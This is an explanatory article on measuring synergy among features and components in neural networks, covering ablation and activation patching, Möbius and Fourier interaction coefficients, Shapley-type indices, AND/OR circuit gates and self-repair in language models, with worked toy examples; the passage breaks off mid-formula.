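# Detecting synergy among features in neural networks without testing every combination

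## Background: features, components and tests that switch them off

A neural network's response to a combination of input features often can't be predicted from its response to each feature alone. For example, "never" and "fails" both sound negative on their own, yet "Her acting never fails to impress" is praise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence as a running example, with a language model that scores reviews as positive or negative. Masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative, because the model now receives "fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, and so miss that the praise comes from the pair.

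Synergy is a joint effect that exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, usually look for it by switching off parts of the input or the network and recording what changes. But a large network has far more combinations of parts than anyone could test.

### Features and components

A feature is any unit that a researcher can switch on or off in a test. The simplest features are words in the input, but features can also be larger units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses words as features for film reviews, whole sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and both image patches and caption words for captioned pictures.

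Other features lie inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Any vector of intermediate values in the network is called an activation.

Components are the structural parts that add to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the two that matter most here, attention heads and neurons. An attention head computes how much each token should draw on each of the others, then adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of their information to the stream. A neuron multiplies the current vector x by a fixed set of weights k, applies a nonlinear function σ, and adds σ(x·k)v to the stream, where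 v is a fixed vector. In a test, a head or a neuron is either on or off, just as an input word is.

Neurons make awkward units of explanation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at better units. It is a second, smaller model that researchers train on the activations of one layer, and it rewrites each activation as a sum:

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

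Each dᵢ is a learned direction that is the same for every input. Each aᵢ is a nonnegative number that gives the strength of feature i on the current token, and it is zero for most features. The product aᵢdᵢ is feature i's contribution. The vector b is a constant, and e is the reconstruction error, which is what the SAE fails to capture. The SAE is trained to keep both the error and the number of active features small.

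The "few" features an SAE activates at once can number in the hundreds. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. One layer's SAEs had about 552 of their 6,144 features active on an average token and still left roughly a tenth of the layer's variance unexplained. Li also trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points and paired up their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its partner changed the encoder's output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. An SAE feature therefore depends partly on the training run that found it, as does any synergy between two such features.

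### Ablation and the response function

Ablation means removing a feature or component and running the model again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the set S of features to keep.
2. Replace every other feature with a stand-in value.
3. Run the model.
4. Read one number from the output.

That number is f(S), and f is the response function. Here and in *ProxySPEX*, S lists the kept features, but in *SPEX* it lists the masked ones, so formulas from the two papers need converting before they can be compared. A model run is one evaluation of the network for one choice of S, and we measure the compute a test needs by its number of model runs. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, apply the same method to input words, internal components and training examples. For training examples, each value of f requires training a new model.

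For three features, f has eight values. The table below gives invented values for the film review, with "never", "fails" and "impress" as the features and the other words always present. A positive score means the model classifies the text as a favourable review.

| Kept features S | Text the model receives | f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | Her acting ▢ ▢ to ▢ | 0 |
| never | Her acting never ▢ to ▢ | −1 |
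| fails | Her acting ▢ fails to ▢ | −2 |
| impress | Her acting ▢ ▢ to impress | +2 |
| never, fails | Her acting never fails to ▢ | +1 |
| never, impress | Her acting never ▢ to impress | −1 |
| fails, impress | Her acting ▢ fails to impress | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | Her acting never fails to impress | +3 |

The effect of adding "never" depends on which other words are present. In the table, adding it to the empty text lowers the score by 1, and adding it when only "impress" is present lowers the score by 3. Adding it raises the score by 3 when only "fails" is present and by 5 when both other words are present. The background of a measurement is the set of other features present when someone measures a feature's effect, and the effect is not fully specified unless the background is stated.

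The stand-in value needs the same care. For words, a mask symbol usually works. For internal parts, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares several options. A researcher can overwrite an activation with zeros, though nothing about the network makes zero a natural value for "absent". The average over a dataset is slightly more principled. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer activation patching, which copies in a value from a run on a different prompt. For example, in a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a head that matters might carry the fact that the text is English, the fact that it concerns a location, or the identity of the landmark. Zeroing the head destroys all of this information, while copying in its value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Patched values also tend to stay closer to what the network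 normally handles.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, draw many stand-in values from reference data and average the model's loss over them. They state that the choice of reference data defines the quantity under study. Two researchers who use different stand-ins are therefore studying different functions f, even if their model and features are the same.

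An SAE feature is removed by subtracting its contribution from the activation. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, take the 16 most active features on a prompt, subtract the contributions of those outside S, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and run the later layers on the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes an equivalent method with more steps: encode the activation, set the chosen features to zero, decode, add back the original reconstruction error, and patch the result in. Without the added error, the test would mix the effect of removing the features with the effect of losing everything the SAE had missed. In one of the paper's experiments, removing nine selected features together cut accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar activity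 left it at 93.6% on average.

Switching off components, such as attention heads, doesn't require a dictionary of features. Butler and colleagues tested the attention heads in a group of layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. For a set S of these heads, they set the output of every other head in the group to zero and defined f(S) as the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history.

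Accuracy is a coarse measure, since a component can matter a good deal without changing any answer from right to wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Probabilities distort a component's effect because they depend exponentially on logits. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit may raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the probability was beforehand. Two components could therefore appear to reinforce each other only because of the scale used to measure their effects.

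### Removal tests and adding tests

A removal test takes features away from the intact model, while an adding test puts features back into the ablated model, where every feature has been replaced. If N is the full set of features, the removal effect of feature i is f(N) − f(N without i), and its adding effect is f(i alone) − f(none). Both are single effects, but the first is measured with all the other features present and the second with all of them replaced.

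The removal and addition tests give different results for the film review. Removing "never" lowers the score by 5 points, "fails" by 4 and "impress" by 2, so all three words look favourable. Adding each word alone to the empty text changes the score by −1, −2 and +2, so "never" and "fails" look unfavourable. Neither test contains an error. The removal figures match the results of the word-by-word methods in *SPEX*, and the addition figures match the everyday sense that "never" and "fails" are negative.

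Experiments on internal components usually start from two prompts, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. A clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, often differing by a word or two, does not. The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations. Noising is a removal test that pastes corrupted activations into the clean run, while denoising is an adding test that pastes clean activations into the corrupted run. For the Colosseum prompt, noising a head tests whether the model can still output "Rome" without that head's information about the landmark. Denoising starts from the Louvre prompt and tests whether the head's clean output is enough to restore "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat noising as evidence about what is necessary and denoising as evidence about what is sufficient,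 and they warn that neither implies the other.

Unlike words or SAE features at a single site, components such as heads can sit in different layers, where later ones depend on earlier ones. "Keeping" a head therefore means something different in noising and denoising runs. In a noising run, a late head that the researcher leaves alone recomputes its output from the corrupted outputs of earlier heads. In a denoising run, the researcher pastes in the head's clean output, which already reflects clean versions of every earlier layer. A value of f(S) for components is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

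### Why most work ranks parts one at a time

The standard measurement in interpretability is to change one component at a time and record how the output changes. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is a typical example. It studies a network with sixteen attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It zeroes each head in turn and ranks the heads by how much the logit difference drops. Zeroing the top two heads caused drops of 1.49 and 1.47, while four heads showed no significant effect. The six highest-ranked heads became the candidate circuit, the set of components that might carry out the task, for closer study.

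Researchers often ablate parts one at a time largely because this limits the computation needed. Single ablations take one run per part for each prompt, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of parts. Even that is too much for large models with many features, and Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as the common shortcut. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all parts at once. Researchers then run actual ablations only on the parts that score highest.

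A ranking is also easy to read, and cutting it off at some point yields a small circuit or a list of parts to prune. Heimersheim and Nanda treat one-at-a-time sweeps as exploration, to be followed by a confirming test that patches many components at once. This is sensible if the sweep finds the right candidates, but it may miss them. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact single-component patching misses joint effects however many runs it uses, and that first-order gradient approximations discard interactions altogether.

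### Why a linear decoder does not make effects add up

The SAE decoder is linear, so feature contributions add to form the activation, but their effects on the output need not add. They would if the rest of the model were affine, meaning that the output equals a constant c plus a fixed weighted sum w·x of the activation's entries. Keeping feature i would then change the output by aᵢ(w·dᵢ) on every background, and single effects would exactly predict the effect of every combination, as Ma and colleagues prove.

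But the rest of the model is not affine. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, u − 1.5), where u starts at 0 and each of two features adds 1 to it. Either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 0.5. The threshold causes this interaction, since the two features' vectors simply add. Attention weights and the normalisation steps that rescale activations between layers also make the response nonlinear, in different ways. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses idealised pairs of sites and finds that the operation connecting them determines which interactions single-site patching cannot detect.

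Even within one feature, the effects of removing two parts separately can differ in total from the effect of removing the whole. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each SAE feature's contribution into a part along a dominant direction of the activations and a part at right angles to it. Fifty features in the language model Pythia-6.9B were tested one at a time, and the increases in prediction loss were summed. Removing the first part raised the loss by a total of 0.686, and removing the second raised it by 1.545. Removing the whole contribution raised it by 1.992, less than the 2.231 sum for the two parts.

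The departure from additivity in real models varies a good deal. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the part of a single patching effect that depends on other components' states is negligible where the model is nearly affine between the clean and the patched activations. Ma and colleagues measured the departure directly by recording f(S) for many random subsets of SAE features and calculating how much of its variation the best-fitting sum of single effects left unexplained. The typical unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, though often small. It was about 2% for subject–verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B. In each of their three main models, the unexplained share was larger for recalling facts than for agreement or simple copying.

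## What it means for an effect to be more than the sum of its parts

When a sum of single effects fails to match a model's response, some features must interact, but the mismatch doesn't show which ones. For two features A and B, the check is simple. Write f(∅) for the response when neither is present. The pairwise difference is the joint change, f(AB) − f(∅), minus the two adding effects, f(A) − f(∅) and f(B) − f(∅):

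Δ = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)

A positive difference means the joint effect is superadditive, and a negative difference means it is subadditive. In the film review, adding "never" alone changes the score by −1, and adding "fails" alone changes it by −2. If these effects were additive, the two words together would give a score of −3. The actual score is +1, so the pairwise difference is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4.

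The same number measures how much one feature changes the effect of the other. Adding "never" has an effect of −1 without "fails" and +3 with it, a change of 4. The pairwise difference also depends on which other features are present. With "impress" present throughout, the difference for "never" and "fails" is 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8.

Whether a combined effect exceeds the sum of its parts also depends on the scale of the output, just as the size of a single effect depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. If two features each raise the odds of an answer from 1 to 3, and both together raise them to 9, the pairwise difference is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. On a logarithmic scale the difference is zero, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*,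 accordingly defines an interaction only with respect to a stated outcome.

### Three or more features

A three-way difference measures how much a third feature changes a pairwise difference. For the film review it is 8 − 4 = 4. Written out, it is

f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(∅)

The same step, repeated, gives the alternating difference for any set U of features on any background T that doesn't overlap with U:

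Δ_U f(T) = Σ (−1)^(|U| − |V|) f(T ∪ V), summed over all subsets V of U

|U| is the number of features in U. The term for the full set has a plus sign, and the sign flips with each feature left out. The sum has 2^|U| terms, so one alternating difference for ten features takes 1,024 model runs.

With three or more features, the alternating difference is no longer the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. Take a majority vote, whose output is 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. No feature does anything alone and all three together give 1, so the joint effect is superadditive. Yet the three-way difference is 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. This can be read as a correction for the pairs, although Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, call it a non-intuitive number. Each of the three pairs has a pairwise difference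 of 1, so the pairwise differences add up to 3, and the three-way term brings the total down to the actual output of 1.

### Möbius coefficients: counting up from nothing

Alternating differences on the empty background are the pieces from which the whole response function can be rebuilt. Suppose that every set R of features makes its own contribution a(R), which appears only when all of R is present. Then

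f(S) = Σ a(R), summed over all subsets R of S

This equation determines the contributions one after another. For the empty set, a(∅) = f(∅), and for a single feature, a(A) = f(A) − f(∅). For a pair, f(AB) = a(∅) + a(A) + a(B) + a(AB), so a(AB) is the pairwise difference. Larger sets follow in the same way, and in general a(R) = Δ_R f(∅).

The number a(R) is the Möbius coefficient of R. Kang and colleagues credit the transform to the economist John Harsanyi's 1958 work on cooperative games, where players replace features and f gives each group's payoff. Game theorists call a(R) the Harsanyi dividend.

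For the film review, the single words have coefficients −1 ("never"), −2 ("fails") and +2 ("impress"). The pair "never, fails" has +4, the two pairs that include "impress" have −2 each, and the triple has +4. The seven coefficients add up to 3, the score of the full sentence.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove a relation that, when inverted, gives Δ_U f(T) as the sum of the coefficients a(U ∪ W) over all subsets W of the background T. With "impress" present, the difference of 8 for "never" and "fails" is therefore the pair's coefficient of 4 plus the triple's 4. If every set larger than U has a coefficient of zero, the difference for U is the same on every background.

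A Möbius coefficient depends on the background state it is measured from. Jansma shows that reversing the order of the subsets in the construction gives "dual" interactions, which are measured from a different background state.

### Fourier coefficients: averaging over backgrounds

The other common way to divide up f favours no background. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. The parity function χ_R is the product of sᵢ over the features in R, so it equals +1 when an even number of them are missing and −1 when an odd number are. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows that every real-valued function of on/off variables is a weighted sum of parity functions, with only one possible choice of weights:

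f(S) = Σ F(R) χ_R(S), summed over all sets R

The weight F(R), called the Fourier coefficient of R, is the average of f(S)χ_R(S) over all 2ⁿ sets S, where n is the number of features. The product of two different parity functions averages to zero, so the terms for all other sets contribute nothing to this average.

That average is closely related to the alternating difference. Group the 2ⁿ sets by the features outside R that they contain, so that each group has one background T. Within a group, χ_R gives f exactly the signs it has in the alternating difference, and the products therefore add up to Δ_R f(T). Each group has 2^|R| members, so

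F(R) = (1/2^|R|) × the average of Δ_R f(T) over all backgrounds T

Ma and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each feature is present independently with probability p. The factor in front is then (p(1 − p))^(|R|/2), which is 1/2^|R| when p = 1/2.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Butler and colleagues in effect assign −1 to a feature that is present, which flips the sign of F(R) for every set of odd size. Their conversion table also gives the average difference as −2F(R) for sets of all sizes, but this is correct only for single features. The general factor in their convention is (−2)^|R|, which Kang and colleagues give.

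In the film review, the difference for "never" and "fails" is 4 without "impress" and 8 with it. The average is 6, so the Fourier coefficient is 6/4 = 1.5. For "never" and "impress", the difference is −2 without "fails" and +2 with it. The average is zero, so the Fourier coefficient is also zero, although the Möbius coefficient is −2.

Fourier coefficients also divide up the variance of f, which over all 2ⁿ sets equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant F(∅). The review scores have a variance of 3. The pair "never, fails" accounts for 75% of it (2.25), the single words together for a sixth, and the triple for a twelfth. The unexplained share that Ma and colleagues measured is then the sum of the squared coefficients for all pairs and larger sets, divided by the variance. That share is five sixths for the toy review. It was typically about 5.5% when Mistral-7B recalled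 facts, and pairs accounted for roughly 83% of that.

Möbius coefficients have no such property, and they are more sensitive to noise. The coefficient of a ten-feature set adds and subtracts 1,024 responses, so independent errors add up to about 32 times the error in a single response, whereas averaging shrinks errors. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise, so they chose the Fourier form.

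### Three-way AND and three-way parity

Two small functions show how far the measures can disagree. Three-way AND outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Three-way parity outputs 1 when an odd number of features is present, so its outputs for zero, one, two and three features are 0, 1, 0 and 1.

The Möbius coefficients of AND are immediate. Every set smaller than the triple has response 0, so every single and pairwise difference on the empty background is 0, and the triple has coefficient 1. For the Fourier coefficients, write AND as the product x₁x₂x₃, where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not. Since xᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2, the product is

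(1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)(1 + s₃)/8

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, each with weight 1/8. The averaging formula gives the same weight for a pair. The difference is 0 when the third feature is absent and 1 when it is present, which averages to 1/2, and a quarter of that is 1/8.

For parity, the pattern is reversed. A single feature raises the output from 0 to 1, so its Möbius coefficient is 1. The coefficient for each pair is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and for the triple it is 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. The product s₁s₂s₃ is +1 exactly when an odd number of the three features is present, so parity equals 1/2 + s₁s₂s₃/2. Apart from the constant, its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is 1/2, on the triple.

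| Function | Coefficient | Constant | Each single | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Möbius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | Fourier | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Parity | Möbius | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Parity | Fourier | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Which of the two is a "pure third-order" interaction therefore depends on the measure. It is AND by Möbius coefficients and parity by Fourier coefficients. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe functions like AND as modelling "pure interaction", because the output requires the whole set and nothing else. But the triple accounts for only one seventh of the variance of AND, with the other six sevenths split equally between single effects and pairs, whereas it accounts for all the variance of parity. Parity isn't superadditive from the empty background, since its three single effects add up to 3 and the joint effect is 1.

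The gap widens as the number of features grows. AND of ten features has one Möbius coefficient and 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each 1/1,024 in size. Parity of ten features has one Fourier coefficient besides the constant term and 1,023 Möbius coefficients, the largest 512 in size. Claiming that a network has "few interactions" is therefore incomplete without specifying which type of coefficient is counted.

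### Average effects and influence

The Banzhaf value of a feature is its single effect averaged over all backgrounds with equal weight. In the sign convention used here, it equals 2F({i}), twice the feature's own Fourier coefficient. It is 1/4 for each feature of AND, because the feature changes the output on one background in four. It is 0 for each feature of parity, because the feature raises the output on half of the backgrounds and lowers it on the other half.

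The film review contains the same kind of cancellation. Adding "fails" changes the score on all four backgrounds, by −2, +2, −4 and +4, but its Banzhaf value is zero. Cancellation requires effects of both signs, so if adding a feature never lowers the output, a Banzhaf value of zero means that the feature has no effect.

Influence avoids the problem by squaring each effect before averaging. The influence of "fails" is (4 + 4 + 16 + 16)/4 = 10, compared with 11 for "never" and 2 for "impress". Squares can't cancel, so a feature has zero influence only if it never changes the output. When the output is always 0 or 1, influence is the share of backgrounds on which the feature changes the output, so it is 1/4 for AND and 1 for parity.

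*Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) gives the formula behind this in Fourier terms. A single effect is twice a signed sum of the coefficients of all sets that contain the feature. Squaring and averaging gives

influence of i = 4 × Σ F(R)², summed over all sets R that contain i

O'Donnell halves the effect before squaring it, which removes the factor of 4 and makes the values a quarter of those given here. A high influence shows that a feature affects the output, but not which other features it interacts with. The total influence over all features tells us more about the order of interactions, because it counts each set of k features k times. Dividing this total by four times the variance gives the average order of the interactions, weighted by their share of the variance. This average is 3 for three-way parity, about 1.7 for three-way AND and about 1.9 for the film review.

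### Shapley-type indices

Much of the work on explaining predictions uses other weightings, based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the response when i is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time. These values sum to f(N) − f(∅), where N is the full set of features, a property game theorists call efficiency.

Researchers have extended the idea to pairs and larger sets with several indices. Each index averages the alternating difference over backgrounds, and *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) collects formulas for comparing their weightings. For a pair, each weighting amounts to including every other feature with probability x, and the indices differ in how x is set. The table applies them to one pair from a four-way AND and one pair from three-way parity, with pairs as the largest sets scored.

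| Index for a pair | Choice of x | Four-way AND | Three-way parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | always 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | always 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | uneven, favours small x | 1/6 | −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | uneven, favours x near 1/2 | 3/10 | 0 |

The Shapley interaction index preserves a recursive rule in which a pair's score is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. The index does not satisfy efficiency, so its scores need not add up to the function's output. In a four-way AND, each of the six pairs receives 1/3, for a total of 2, though the function never exceeds 1.

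Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to restore efficiency. The user chooses a largest order k. The index gives each set smaller than k its Möbius coefficient and divides the remainder among the sets of size k, so higher-order interactions don't affect the scores of the smaller sets. In the four-way AND with k = 2, each of the six pairs gets 1/6 and the single features get zero.

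Faith-Shap instead fits the scores of all sets up to the largest order by weighted least squares, so that their sums match f as closely as possible, and exactly on the empty and full sets. This also preserves efficiency, but a better fit can make individual scores harder to interpret. In the four-way AND, each single feature gets a score of −1/5, although no feature ever lowers the output.

These choices can even change the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for eleven people that needs at least two. Each participant adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because of poor cooperation. The Shapley-Taylor score for a pair is +0.1, the Shapley interaction score is 0, Faith-Shap gives −0.091, and the Banzhaf interaction is −0.113. The scores disagree because of cases where few others are present. With nobody else present, the second person makes the task possible,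 so the pairwise difference is +1.9. With one other person present it is −1.1, and with more it is −0.1. Tsai and colleagues consider the negative scores the right ones because each added pair lowers the payoff, but the positive score correctly reflects that nobody can start alone.

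## Why removing parts and adding parts give opposite verdicts on synergy

The same function can look superadditive when a researcher adds features and subadditive when the researcher removes them. Take two features, A and B, and an output that is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise (AND). When the background is empty, adding A or B alone does nothing, but adding both raises the output by 1. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects, so AND is superadditive in an adding test. When the model is intact, removing either feature lowers the output by 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, which is less than the 2 that the single effects add up to, so AND is subadditive in a removal test.

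Both verdicts reverse for OR, where the output is 1 when at least one feature is present. Either feature alone produces the full output, so adding the other has no further effect. Removing either alone also has no effect, while removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

| Function | Adding one | Adding both | Removing one | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 (superadditive) | 1 | 1 (subadditive) |
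| OR | 1 | 1 (subadditive) | 0 | 1 (superadditive) |
| Sum | 1 | 2 (additive) | 1 | 2 (additive) |

This reversal holds for every function of two features. The drop from removing both, minus the two single drops, is

[f(AB) − f(∅)] − [f(AB) − f(B)] − [f(AB) − f(A)] = −[f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)] = −Δ

A removal test therefore yields the pairwise difference with its sign flipped. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves a related result for sets of any size, that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if the masked and unmasked states are swapped. This happens because "A or B" fails only when A and B are both missing, which is an AND condition on their absence.

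In a larger network, the two tests usually have different backgrounds, so their verdicts need not be opposite. For "never" and "impress" in the film review, adding each word alone changes the score by −1 and +2, and adding both changes it by −1, which is less than the sum of +1. Removing each word alone lowers the score by 5 and 2, and removing both lowers it by 5, which is less than the sum of 7. The pair is subadditive in both tests because "fails" is present in only one of them and changes the sign of the pair's interaction.

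With three or more features, the two tests can also agree. A majority vote of three is superadditive in both, since neither adding one feature to none nor removing one from three changes the output. Three-way parity is subadditive in both. AND and OR, however, get opposite verdicts from the two tests for any number of inputs. Removing all n inputs of an AND changes the output as much as removing one, so the joint removal effect is 1/n of the sum of the individual effects.

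### AND and OR circuits in patching experiments

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for activation patching. In their hypothetical circuit, components A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. If C computes AND, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising them one at a time finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted. If C computes OR, denoising either input restores the behaviour, while noising them one at a time misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when parallel heads back each other up.

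Their worked example is an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt is random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because neither the head's output nor the embedding of "Peace" has any effect without the other. A researcher who ran only the denoising sweep would find the neuron that combines the two inputs but would have no evidence of what those inputs are.

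### Telling AND, OR and ADDER gates apart

Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to label the connections in a circuit. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component, the sender, into another, the receiver. Several senders form an AND gate if the receiver needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions simply add up.

In a toy transformer, the same kind of rectifying function produces all three gates with different constants and signs. Two attention heads each contribute 1 to a sum x when active. A receiver that computes max(0, x − 1) is an AND gate, and one that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, the receiver computes max(0, x) and one head contributes 1.5 instead of 1, so the output is 1 or 1.5 when one head is active and 2.5 when both are.

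To label edges in a real model, Chen and colleagues run a circuit-discovery algorithm once with noising and once with denoising, and compare the two lists of edges:

- Edges that appear only in the noising circuit are AND edges.
- Edges that appear only in the denoising circuit are OR edges.
- Edges that appear in both are ADDER edges.

They checked the labels on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each receiver, they removed one or two edges of the same type, repeated this 30 times, and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Removing two AND edges moved it about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge moved it little, and removing two ADDER edges moved it clearly more than removing one. The OR result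 partly follows from the labelling, since an edge gets that label only if noising it had too little effect. The AND result is better evidence, because the labelling didn't require the second removal to add so little.

The search algorithm also affects what a test finds. Most circuit-discovery methods use only noising. ACDC, a greedy search, tries removing each edge in turn and leaves out those that seem unimportant. At an OR gate with two edges, it discards the first because the output doesn't change and then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which edge survives. EAP, a gradient method, misses both because it scores each edge with all the others in place. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and found that circuits from noising alone varied more than circuits from noising and denoising combined.

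In the IOI circuit that ACDC recovered, AND edges mostly joined components with different functions, while OR edges into a receiver came almost entirely from components with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which detect repeated patterns in the text, fed the same later head through OR edges. This fits the idea that the inputs to an OR gate are spare copies of each other, while an AND gate combines different information.

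The proportions of the gates are harder to interpret because they depend on the algorithm at least as much as on GPT-2 small. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP found far fewer OR edges. A third method, EdgePruning, learns a mask over all edges and found few OR or AND edges. Chen and colleagues explain that EdgePruning evaluates edges by their individual effects, and a gate that needs two edges splits its effect between them.

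The labels also depend on where each list is cut off. If an ADDER edge passes the noising threshold but just misses the denoising threshold, the comparison labels it an AND edge, even though its effect doesn't require other edges to be present. Chen and colleagues tested this by fixing a noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. ADDER edges were mislabeled as AND edges when the denoising circuit was much too small, and as OR edges when it was much too large. They chose circuits of roughly equal size as the best compromise.

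Using circuits of equal size also introduces a bias. Removing the shared edges from two circuits of exactly equal size leaves the same number in each, so the counts of AND and OR edges will always match, whatever the network computes. The near-equal counts from ACDC may partly reflect this. The three labels also don't cover every function, since the inputs of a three-way majority vote have no single effect in either test.

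### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known OR-like structures in language models are backup heads. As Heimersheim and Nanda recount, Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while studying the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Name-mover heads in the late layers copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated a name mover, other heads took over copying the name. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair. The repair made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a component that adds 1 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3 in a removal test.

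*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly this distorts removal tests. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one by 2.57 on average. Removing the three main name movers reduces this margin by only 0.28, about 11%. Removing them together with eight documented backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The group therefore counts as strongly synergistic under the removal test, even though the extra damage comes from the heads' ability to replace one another.

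Gong and colleagues turned that excess into a search method. They measure the effect of ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions, of every order, with members of the removed set. A single comparison therefore captures high-order interactions without testing each one, but it gives only their total. With 141 candidates, the method needs 284 evaluations per prompt.

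On the IOI circuit, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the rate fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore depends on knowing which main components to remove first.

Compensation can also come from parts that were already active. Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024 that some of it comes from normalisation, which rescales the remaining signals after an ablation, and some from neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured these contributions in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair came from changes in other heads and layers. The rest came from normalisation and from "copy-suppression" heads,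 which normally lower the score of the token the model is about to predict and lower it less once that prediction weakens.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair doesn't involve a backup switching on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and gradually changed the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. They write the strength of that signal as λ, which is +1 for its normal value, 0 for the midpoint between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. A dormant backup would stay at its resting level until the signal had fallen past some point. Instead, the contributions of downstream units closely followed straight lines:

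contribution = own + γλ

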